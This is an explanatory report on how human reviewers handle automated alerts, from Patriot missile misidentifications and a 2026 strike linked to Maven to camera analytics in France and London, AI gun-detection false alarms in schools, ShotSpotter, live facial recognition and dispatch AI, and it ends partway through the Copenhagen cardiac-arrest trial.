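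A second check should have caught the mistake. Patriot sends an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply from the Tornado. The battery lacked the codes for one type of reply, and the aircraft's equipment for sending another had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had incomplete information about the air traffic around them. The inquiry found that they had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

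In this case, the crew had a strong head start and almost no contrary evidence. A minute is plenty of time when evidence arrives at 0.5 a second, as in the worked example, but it adds almost nothing when the rate is close to zero. The lack of a reply to the identification check even seemed to support the classification. Waiting would probably still have helped, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, the crew could have died while they waited.

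A US Defense Science Board task force explained in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) why even a very small rate of such errors could be fatal. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war's main phase, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The task force also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated the system. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but most objects in the sky in this war were friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

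John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, argues that putting a person in charge of the final decision was not enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the shootings to two earlier failures. Tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but neither the software nor the training adequately addressed the problem. Crews also practised routine drills more than the judgement needed to recognise an unusual case. He quotes a senior air-defence officer who described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

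Telling crews to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have helped in only one of these cases, because the Vincennes crew needed to believe the altitude on their screen and the Patriot crew needed to doubt the missile symbol on theirs. Hawley's emphasis on training for unusual cases fits both better, since crews have to know in advance which reading can settle the question and how to get it in the time available. That reading was altitude for the Vincennes, but for the Tornado it would have had to come from working identification equipment and communications.

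### The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because several teams could have worked at once and planners could have chosen targets beforehand. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's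 Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

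## What did trials of camera analytics in working control rooms find?

Camera analytics is software that examines live video and alerts an operator to certain events. Working control rooms in France and London tried it while their staff handled real incidents and other duties. How useful the alerts are depends on how much the staff would have seen without them.

### What operators see without alerts

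People detect a smaller share of events when they watch many screens. In the 1970s, Tickner and Poulton asked people to look for suspicious events in television pictures of a prison. They detected 83% of the events with 4 monitors, 84% with 9 and 64% with 16. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites this result alongside a survey of 11 control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras, with up to 175 on display at once. Operators in large control rooms therefore probably detect less than 64% of events.

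Operators cope with having many cameras by choosing a few to watch. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee, Scotland, who had about 100 live cameras and a wall of 47 monitors. Both spent more than 90% of their time on a personal screen that showed one camera at a time. One of them did not look at the wall at all in two of three sessions. They chose cameras according to where they expected trouble, so they watched nightclubs closely at night and hardly at all in mid-morning. The recordings cover only 90 minutes of two people's work, but they suggest that an alert could help most with an event that nobody expects at that place and time.

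Railways have even fewer operators per camera. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, and a few dozen video operators. The transport authority for the Paris region said that ordinary video does not detect events and only lets staff check alarms that reach them in other ways.

### The French trial

*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the official report on the French trial by the Comité d'évaluation, which the law created to evaluate it. Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events in about 70 places. The trial covered about 800 cameras at its largest.

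SNCF and RATP used only four of the eight permitted types of event: abandoned objects, entry to a closed area, sudden crowd movements and overcrowding. The other four were weapons, people or vehicles moving in the wrong direction, a person on the ground after a fall, and fires. Wintics supplied the software in the Paris region and Videtics in Cannes.

The four services sent the alerts to different people:

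| Service | Who received the alerts | Most cameras in one test | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police | Video operators at separate consoles in police command rooms | About 190 | 2 hours |
| SNCF | Eight volunteers from the existing video team, on their usual system | 300 | Three 2-hour modules |
| RATP | Staff in a separate room, who passed credible alerts to the security post | 300 | About 1 hour |
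| Cannes | One municipal police officer per shift, in a separate room | 17 | 1 day per event |

SNCF added no staff, because early tests had produced few alerts. The Paris police had to take an operator off other work to handle alerts, which was difficult during the Olympics. The software made no sound, so that operator had to keep watching the alert screen. The operator also had to enter each alert in a spreadsheet by hand.

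The Cannes trial had the worst start. During the city's film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, which gave the officer on duty an average of one to check every 30 seconds, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 alerts (69%), and none of these required anyone to go and look.

The results from the other services varied greatly by type of event. In this table, a software error is an alert for something that was not there, and a relevant alert is one that the service considered useful for its work:

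| Service and period | Event | Alerts | Software errors | Relevant alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Entry to a closed area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Entry to a closed area | 893 | 233 (26%) | Not given |
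| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 42 (10%) | Not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | Not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) | Not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | Not given |

The police considered 55 of the 431 alerts they received during the Paralympics useful, but did not break them down by event. They kept no such statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet using the software enough.

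The software is well suited to closed areas because it only has to detect a person inside a zone. To recognise an abandoned bag, it must also determine whether the owner is nearby, and it could not tell one person from another. It could therefore mistake a stranger who stopped beside a bag for the owner, or miss a seated owner whose clothes matched the wall. It performed worst at detecting fires and falls. It flagged illuminated signs and sunlit fountains as fires, and in Cannes it flagged a pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police dropped fall detection before live use.

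Some of the services' own totals may be unreliable. SNCF said that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. Given its other figures, that would require at least 684 correct alerts for closed areas during the Olympics alone, but SNCF counted only 660 across all six events.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives from operational ones. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a puddle as a bag. In an operational false positive, the software detects something it was set up to detect, but staff have no reason to act on it, such as an authorised maintenance worker on the tracks. The employee's login from a business trip in the earlier cyber security example is also an operational false positive.

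Some cases are hard to classify, such as a suitcase that stands alone for a minute while its owner waits just off camera. The software has described the picture correctly, and an operator may still want to check.

The results differ greatly between the two standards. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, so 38% of the alerts were true by the technical standard and 8% by the operational one. Of RATP's 1,546 alerts for closed areas, 79% were true by the technical standard and 0.7% by the operational one. A perfect detector would have eliminated the 324 technically false alerts, but RATP's staff would still have received 1,211 correct ones that they did not need.

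Better settings can remove some of these. A service can limit the hours in which the software watches a zone, or set a minimum time between two alerts from the same camera. RATP chose 30 seconds because a longer gap could have hidden a second event.

Whether an alert is relevant also depends on whether security staff are already nearby. RATP attributed its low figures to the many security teams in its stations during the Games. On an ordinary night, an operator might have had to send someone to the same intrusion, so the 0.7% figure probably understates how useful the alerts would be in normal service.

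Very few alerts led to action on the ground. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, and SNCF recorded seven, or about one for every 220 alerts. Cannes sent officers out once, for a blunt sword someone had won at a funfair. RATP's staff passed 62 cases to the security post, and RATP counts them all as interventions, but according to the committee only a few led anyone to intervene.

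A few interventions may still be worth the money. SNCF's share of the contract was about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of the seven interventions, not counting staff time. In one of them, a person had gone under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. SNCF said an accident there could have disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours.

The software was most useful where few people were watching but somebody could arrive quickly. The police intervention took place at Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing venue, where cameras covered a large closed area with no permanent patrol. Officers on bicycles were close by, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived. SNCF chose stations by the same reasoning, leaving out those that already had many officers and those where nobody could have come in time.

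### Working with the alerts

Operators had little control over the software. They had to work out from the plain picture what had triggered an alert, and they could not pause a camera that kept sending alerts, for example while a maintenance team worked in a closed area. At SNCF, an interior ministry official had to be present when anyone switched off a camera or redrew a zone.

RATP wanted the trigger for each alert marked on the screen, but SNCF preferred its operators to examine the picture without being influenced by the software.

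Training was short because the software was easy to use. The Paris police had two hours, which covered settings and record-keeping. The Comité d'évaluation asked whether future training should also explain how staff ought to treat an alert. Skitka's flight experiments give some support for adding this, since students who learned about both kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong instructions.

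Results improved during the year as staff and suppliers got better at choosing cameras and settings. The software itself did not learn from the cameras. For its later events, Cannes raised the alert threshold, gave officers several screens so that they could do other work, and replaced the handwritten register with an electronic one. Officers who had called the first system discouraging were satisfied with the new one. SNCF and RATP, however, had prepared their cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics caused so many errors that some cameras had to go offline.

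### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested similar software at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* reports more than 44,000 detections. About 25,000 of these, mostly fare evasion, went into a database without alerting station staff, because TfL and the unions feared that staff who confronted people could face violence. More than 19,000 went to supervisors in real time, about 55 a day. The totals include incidents that TfL staged as tests.

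Supervisors acknowledged more than 60% of the alerts they received, with rates of 63% for crime and anti-social behaviour but only 36% for safeguarding. The safeguarding alerts covered people who stood beyond the yellow line or sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL had based some of the time limits on past suicide attempts.

The number of alerts does not explain the low rate, because 55 a day is only two or three an hour, compared with about 119 an hour for the officer in Cannes. TfL had agreed with the unions that use would be voluntary, and some supervisors did not want the system. Others rarely worked at the station and forgot how to log in. Acknowledgements fell in the last months of the trial. But supervisors could read an alert and make an announcement without touching the tablet, so they may still have acted on some of the alerts they did not acknowledge.

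TfL's response-time figures are hard to use. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average, so TfL set the software to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour. This can lower the average even if nobody responds sooner.

TfL also reports that staff marked only 1% of alerts, or about 190 of the 19,000, as invalid, meaning that the software had made a mistake. Staff probably left many false alerts unmarked, since alerts for unfolded bicycles and e-scooters alone numbered 644, and TfL switched them off because so many were false. The 1% also excludes operational false positives, which supervisors were supposed to mark as valid with no action required.

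TfL removed several other alerts because staff complained about them. The litter detector was accurate, but supervisors did not want a message about every newspaper and paper cup. A detector at one platform gate correctly sent an alert each time a train driver walked through after emptying a train. Night staff asked to receive only alerts about a person on the track while the station was closed. TfL could make these changes during the trial, a kind of control the French operators lacked.

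The clearest effect on staff was that supervisors made extra announcements about standing behind the yellow line in response to more than 300 alerts. TfL gives no comparison of accidents with and without the software, so it is unknown whether the announcements prevented any.

### How many events did the software miss?

Neither trial produced a miss rate. TfL's team staged incidents and searched recordings for events that the software had missed. The team used missed cases of fare evasion to improve the detector, and detections then rose sharply, which suggests that the early version had missed many cases. But TfL did not report what share of events the software missed before or after the change.

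The French services did even less. SNCF compared the alerts with incidents that staff had reported and found none that the software should have detected. This method cannot reveal events that both the software and staff missed. It did show a gap in coverage. When the Gare de Lyon became overcrowded on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set to detect crowding covered the affected area.

The Paris police made no such comparison until the Comité d'évaluation asked for one. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols in the closed area, and a later check confirmed that no other patrols had gone there that day. This is weak evidence, because software that misses half of all intrusions would still detect both patrols a quarter of the time.

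Some settings also made it impossible to tell whether the software was missing incidents. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. In Cannes, overcrowding alerts required more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and none came during the festival. The lack of alerts could equally mean that the crowds were calm or that the detector didn't work.

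The committee had wanted staff to stage events in real conditions, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area. The test need not be large. If staff staged 60 intrusions and the software detected them all, they could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of intrusions of that kind. Without such a figure, operators cannot know how far to rely on the software when it sends no alert.

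### Why France extended the trial

The people who used the software mostly liked it. Five of six SNCF video operators in an internal survey wanted the trials to continue, and one said the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. RATP's staff were also enthusiastic. Police operators were more divided, and one said the software was perhaps the future but not the present. SNCF's operators had volunteered, so their opinions may be more favourable than those of a whole control room.

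Staff can have good reasons to value software that rarely leads to an intervention. RATP said it had halved its response time after an alert. Quick checks can prevent unnecessary disruption. SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year and has 20 minutes to investigate each one. If an alert comes while the owner is still in the station, staff may find the owner before they have to stop any trains. But the trial did not measure how often staff did so.

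Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, reviewed the trial for the French Senate and concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. Most events lasted only two or three days, and the heavy police presence at the Olympics meant the software could add little. The senators recommended a longer trial, with more freedom for the services to choose and adjust the software, better training and a clearer evaluation.

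France has since extended the trial twice, first to 2027 and then to 2030. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, describes the second extension in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). That extension is in article 50 of a security law from the summer of 2026. The 2024 trial covered only large sporting, recreational and cultural events, with permits of up to a month. The new law also allows the software around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, with permits of up to three months that the authorities can renew while the threat lasts.

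Longer permits would solve one problem of the 2024 trial by giving staff time to improve the settings and use the software on ordinary days. They would also make it practical to stage events and count how many the software misses. In September 2026, however, La Quadrature du Net wrote that it was still unclear which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would continue.

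## Why do wrong alerts still lead to police action after a person has reviewed them?

Human review can fail to stop a wrong alert in three ways. Reviewers may agree with the software. They may spot the mistake but fail to tell everyone who has already seen the alert. The people who pass the alert on may also leave out that it was uncertain, so officers hear about a definite gun instead of a possible one. All three happened within 20 minutes at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025.

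### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches video from the school's cameras for guns, flagged something in his hand.

The school district had connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras across all its schools. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how the process is meant to work. Trained safety staff in the district's central office look at each alert and either validate it, in which case they call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody does anything more. Other employees receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". The update gives this timeline:

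| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

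The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises what happened next, according to the students' later lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the teenagers, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer then said, "It's the Omnilert."

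### The vendor's reviewers agreed with the software

Omnilert's staff had checked the picture before the district received it. Blake Mitchell, a spokesperson, told Griffin (2025) that the staff "verified" the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it within seconds. Mitchell said most people would still think it looked like a gun, while Allen, who saw the picture that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips. Mitchell attributed the resemblance to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it.

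Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

Other people who saw the picture recognised the mistake. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers at the scene thought the object looked more like a bag, but by then they had searched Allen and knew the alert was wrong. The three officials who cancelled the alert did not have the result of a search, so their judgement is better evidence that a careful viewer could see the error. They also had more information than the company's staff. Mitchell described the staff as reviewing an image, while the district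 also received a short video and the camera's location.

The company's reviewers remove most of the software's mistakes. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert*, reports the inspector general's finding that they filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

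In their lawsuit, the students call the other 99% false positives. Matthews points out that some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. These are operational false positives, like many of the alerts in the French trial, and the published figures don't separate them from plain mistakes like the one at Kenwood.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts needed the police, so scores that high would have to be very rare if nine in ten alerts with them showed guns. The score probably measures how closely an image resembles the software's examples of guns, so a reviewer who reads it as the chance that a gun is present will trust it far too much.

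The company's reviewers also have a reason to forward doubtful pictures. If they forward a harmless one, the district can still cancel the alert, but if they hold back a picture of a real gun, nobody else will see it. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the attacker's handgun. Cases like that push vendors towards forwarding more pictures. Doing so is sensible if everyone who later handles the alert knows that "verified" means only that the picture deserves another look.

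### The cancellation did not reach the principal

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal, Kate Smith, opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone who zoomed in on a phone in this way could miss the text message announcing the cancellation.

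By Smith's account to investigators, the principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and speaking to police, who said that officers had already cleared the school grounds. But the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the lawsuit by the students' lawyers, says that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active.

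Whichever account is correct, the cancellation only worked if each recipient noticed a second message. The video looked the same before and after 7:06, and nobody can withdraw a screenshot. The system also didn't require the safety staff to check who had read the cancellation before they treated the matter as closed. Stamping "cancelled" across the video would have made the cancellation much harder to miss.

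The district gave two accounts of what Smith should have done. Two days after the incident, its spokesperson told Griffin that Smith did not know about the cancellation and so followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. In its 28 October update, the district said instead that principals received alerts only for awareness, and that administrators with concerns would contact the district's safety or school directors. But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman outside the school, and has seen no message that anyone has dealt with it, is unlikely to treat it as only for awareness.

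The inspector general could not confirm how well the district had prepared its staff. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs.

The police could also have stopped the response without reaching the principal. The department's own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, so someone in the department knew by 7:06 that there was no gun. The precinct learned of the incident from a telephone call 11 minutes later. The official timeline does not indicate that anyone at the precinct could see the alert's status or knew to ask about it.

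The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app so that they see alerts in the same format, and train executives and police twice a year. Nearby Charles County already restricts alerts to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that there had been no false positives in the county. He may have meant that none had reached the police, since his team presumably finds some harmless alerts during its reviews.

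Sending alerts to fewer people can leave out someone at the school who might recognise a student or know about a rehearsal. Charles County's security team still gets some of this knowledge by sending the principal a picture and asking who is in it. The principal does not have to decide whether to call the police.

### A cancelled alert became a person with a weapon

The resource officer called the precinct because it was after school hours. Officers then drove to Kenwood in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report did not mention that the alert came from software, that the evidence was a brief video, or that three trained people had found no gun in it. The principal had not seen the cancellation and so could not pass it on, but the software's involvement was known and could have been included.

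The missing details change how likely a gun is. Suppose that 1% of the alerts reaching the district show a real gun, and that the district's reviewers cancel 95% of the wrong alerts and 5% of the real ones. The chance that a cancelled alert shows a real gun is then about 1 in 1,900. An officer who hears only that someone at a school has a weapon will reasonably assume that the chance is far higher.

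A second person's report can also seem like independent confirmation when it isn't. If a witness had independently reported seeing a gun, and such a report were ten times as likely with a gun present as without one, the chance that there was a gun would have risen from 1% to about 9%. Smith, the principal, had watched the same video as everyone else, so the principal's report should have counted for much less.

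A wrong description from a dispatcher may make officers more likely to shoot an unarmed person. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2020) reports an experiment in which 306 officers faced a simulated encounter with a man who quickly pulled an object from his pocket. When the object was a telephone, 28% of officers who had been told nothing about it shot him, compared with 62% of those the dispatcher had told that he appeared to be holding a gun and 6% of those who had heard that he was talking on a telephone. Officers in a simulator face no real danger, so these percentages may not carry over to the street.

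The county police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a fair defence of the individual officers, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the department, which had better information than it gave them.

### The district's defence and the lawsuit

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that she also rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation, suggesting that staff already reviewed the system regularly. Rogers was right that the district's reviewers had caught the error, but their review failed in its purpose of preventing an unnecessary police response.

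The inspector general found that part of the problem lay outside the software. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which can create dangerous situations. The district accepted the recommendations and said that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. By then, police had searched another school in the county, Parkville High School, because of an Omnilert alert. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students had to move during the search and that officers found no weapon.

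Investigators found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and not everyone in his family was persuaded. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Investigators cannot answer that by analysing the software, because the principal made that decision. Even software that ignores race can make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if a camera shows dark skin and dark objects less clearly. Testing for that would require comparing false-alert rates between groups.

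On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. In *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says that the district lacked adequate protocols to stop cancelled alerts from reaching armed officers, though it knew the system regularly produced false ones. The students allege that the police detained and searched them unlawfully and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

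No court has tested these claims. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the case, quotes Omnilert as saying it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families had experienced. According to both the complaint and the district's timeline, officials cancelled the alert well before the police arrived, but the two accounts differ on who was at fault for what followed.

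Maryland is studying how its schools detect weapons. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) defines the task as finding ways to detect deadly weapons and report them rapidly to the police. The Kenwood case is a reason to give equal attention to how quickly a school can withdraw such a report.

### A clarinet in Florida

The district corrected the vendor's mistake at Kenwood, but in a Florida case seven weeks later, the correction came only after police had gone to the school. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes, another gun-detection system, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. The company's reviewers, who work from a remote centre, judged that it could be a rifle, and the school locked down. The student was wearing military-style clothes for a themed dress-up day and holding the clarinet like a gun.

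The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Washington Post that this was not an error and that sending the police was better than not sending them. If the image did look like a rifle, a reviewer weighing a possible massacre against an unnecessary lockdown could reasonably pass it on. But the dress-up day made a harmless explanation much more likely, and the school knew about it while a remote reviewer probably did not. The reviewer could not have learned this by looking at the picture for longer, but might have from a quick call to the school.

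### Gunshot alerts

Errors by the people who review ShotSpotter alerts are much harder to identify than a clarinet mistaken for a gun, because a sound leaves less physical evidence than an object. Officers who find no shell casings cannot tell whether the reviewer mistook a firework for a shot or the gunman used a revolver, which does not eject its casings.

The measured accuracy of alerts depends heavily on how these unresolved cases are counted. In June 2023, New York officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. The alerts were 95% accurate if the unresolved cases count as correct, but 13% accurate if they count as errors. Of the 169 alerts that officers could settle, 72% were real, but those may not be typical of the rest.

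Chicago's Office of Inspector General found a similar pattern in 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, the city's police received 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, and officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9%. The company replied that a lack of evidence does not mean that nobody fired a gun. It puts its accuracy at 97%, but it relies on police customers to report mistakes. A department that cannot tell what caused most alerts will report few mistakes, so 97% is probably too high, while 9% probably understates the share of alerts caused by gunfire.

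The Chicago inspectors also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. An unconfirmed alert is weak evidence about anyone nearby. But the alert map counts every published alert and doesn't show how many of them officers could confirm, so a hundred alerts can make a street look dangerous even if many were fireworks.

Because ShotSpotter publishes only definite classifications, officers cannot learn from an alert that a reviewer had doubts. This matters most when they arrive expecting gunfire. In January 2024, two Chicago officers were responding to a ShotSpotter alert when they heard a bang, and one of them fired at an unarmed boy and missed. The city's police oversight office said the noise had probably been fireworks. A label such as "possible firework" might still justify sending officers, but with a different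 warning.

### Live facial recognition

Police who use live facial recognition can check an alert by asking the person who they are, an option unavailable to reviewers of gun and gunshot alerts. But this check comes after the stop, so a mistake can affect an innocent person before officers discover it.

In London, the Metropolitan Police usually put cameras on a van in a busy street. Software measures each passing face and compares it with a watchlist, typically of people wanted by the police or the courts. If the similarity score exceeds the threshold, officers receive an alert that shows the street image beside the watchlist image. They compare the two, look for the person in the crowd and decide whether to speak to them. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and officers may have only seconds before the person walks out of sight.

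Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the force's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could analyse 42 alerts:

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
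| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half. Their review then raised the share of correct matches from 21% of the alerts with a known outcome to 36% of the people they stopped. This was useful, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had still been wrongly matched. The numbers are small, and some of the 16 rejections may have been mistakes, because officers never checked the identities of the people they let pass. Fussey and Murray described a presumption to intervene, in which officers tended to defer to the system and treated an alert as a reason to act.

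Deference may not be the whole explanation, according to later work. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021), Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes draw on observations of facial recognition trials in London and South Wales. They argue that officers still used their own judgement, but that the technology shaped it by directing their suspicion at a particular person. An officer who has picked out a face in the crowd because of an alert may then read ordinary behaviour, such as turning away from the cameras, as a sign of guilt.

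Either the software has since become far more accurate or the police have become stricter about when it sends an alert, and probably both. The Metropolitan Police reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces, received 2,077 alerts, of which it counted ten as false, and made 962 arrests. That is about one false alert for every 315,000 faces scanned, the figure the force prefers to quote, or one in 208 alerts, which is more useful to an officer reviewing an alert. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, but ten cases are too few to establish how large any difference between groups might be.

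With ten false alerts in 203 deployments, an officer could also work at many deployments without seeing one. Operators in the experiments described earlier were worst at catching errors that they rarely saw, so the officers who now review these alerts may be less prepared for a wrong one than officers were in 2019, when almost all the alerts they saw were wrong. The totals are not enough to test this, because they do not include the share of wrong matches that officers rejected before stopping anyone.

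The headline figures also leave out information needed to judge human review. They don't count people on the watchlist who walked past without causing an alert. More than half of the alerts did not end in an arrest, and the figures don't show whether those stops were useful. A match can also correctly identify someone who has already dealt with the matter that put them on the list, which makes it another operational false positive.

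The totals also do not show how long officers take to abandon a wrong match. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, outside London Bridge station after a false match. He said that they held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identity documents. He later took the force to the High Court. In the annual statistics, his stop counts as one false alert, as it would have if officers had let him go after ten seconds.

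## Do AI recommendations improve emergency call handling and dispatch?

Software can recognise more cardiac arrests from emergency calls than dispatchers do, but showing dispatchers its alerts has not clearly led them to recognise more. Other systems rank patients who are waiting for an ambulance, suggest which callers do not need one, or report wildfires before anyone calls. Most studies of these systems measure the software's accuracy, and far fewer measure dispatchers' decisions or what happened to the people who needed help.

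### What a dispatcher has to do

An ambulance dispatcher hears an incomplete account from a caller who may be frightened or in a different room from the patient. The dispatcher asks questions, decides how urgent the case is, sends help and tells the caller what to do until it arrives. In a cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood, the dispatcher has only a minute or two to do all of this. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, estimate that every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

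Cardiac arrests are hard to recognise by telephone. The patient is unconscious, so someone else has to call, and that person may mistake the patient's gasps for normal breathing. Arrests are also rare, making up about 1% of emergency calls in Copenhagen, where each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 arrests a year.

Unlike most camera alerts, an alert during a call reaches a dispatcher who is already working on the case, so it helps only if the dispatcher has not yet reached the same conclusion.

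### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. Software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random-number program assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it.

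The software flagged more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers recognised, but a much larger share of its alerts were false alarms. It processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed. It flagged 85.0% of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers judged to be arrests.

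The trial included 5,242 flagged calls. The researchers then excluded 4,588 of them, mostly because there had been no arrest, and compared how dispatchers handled the other 654:

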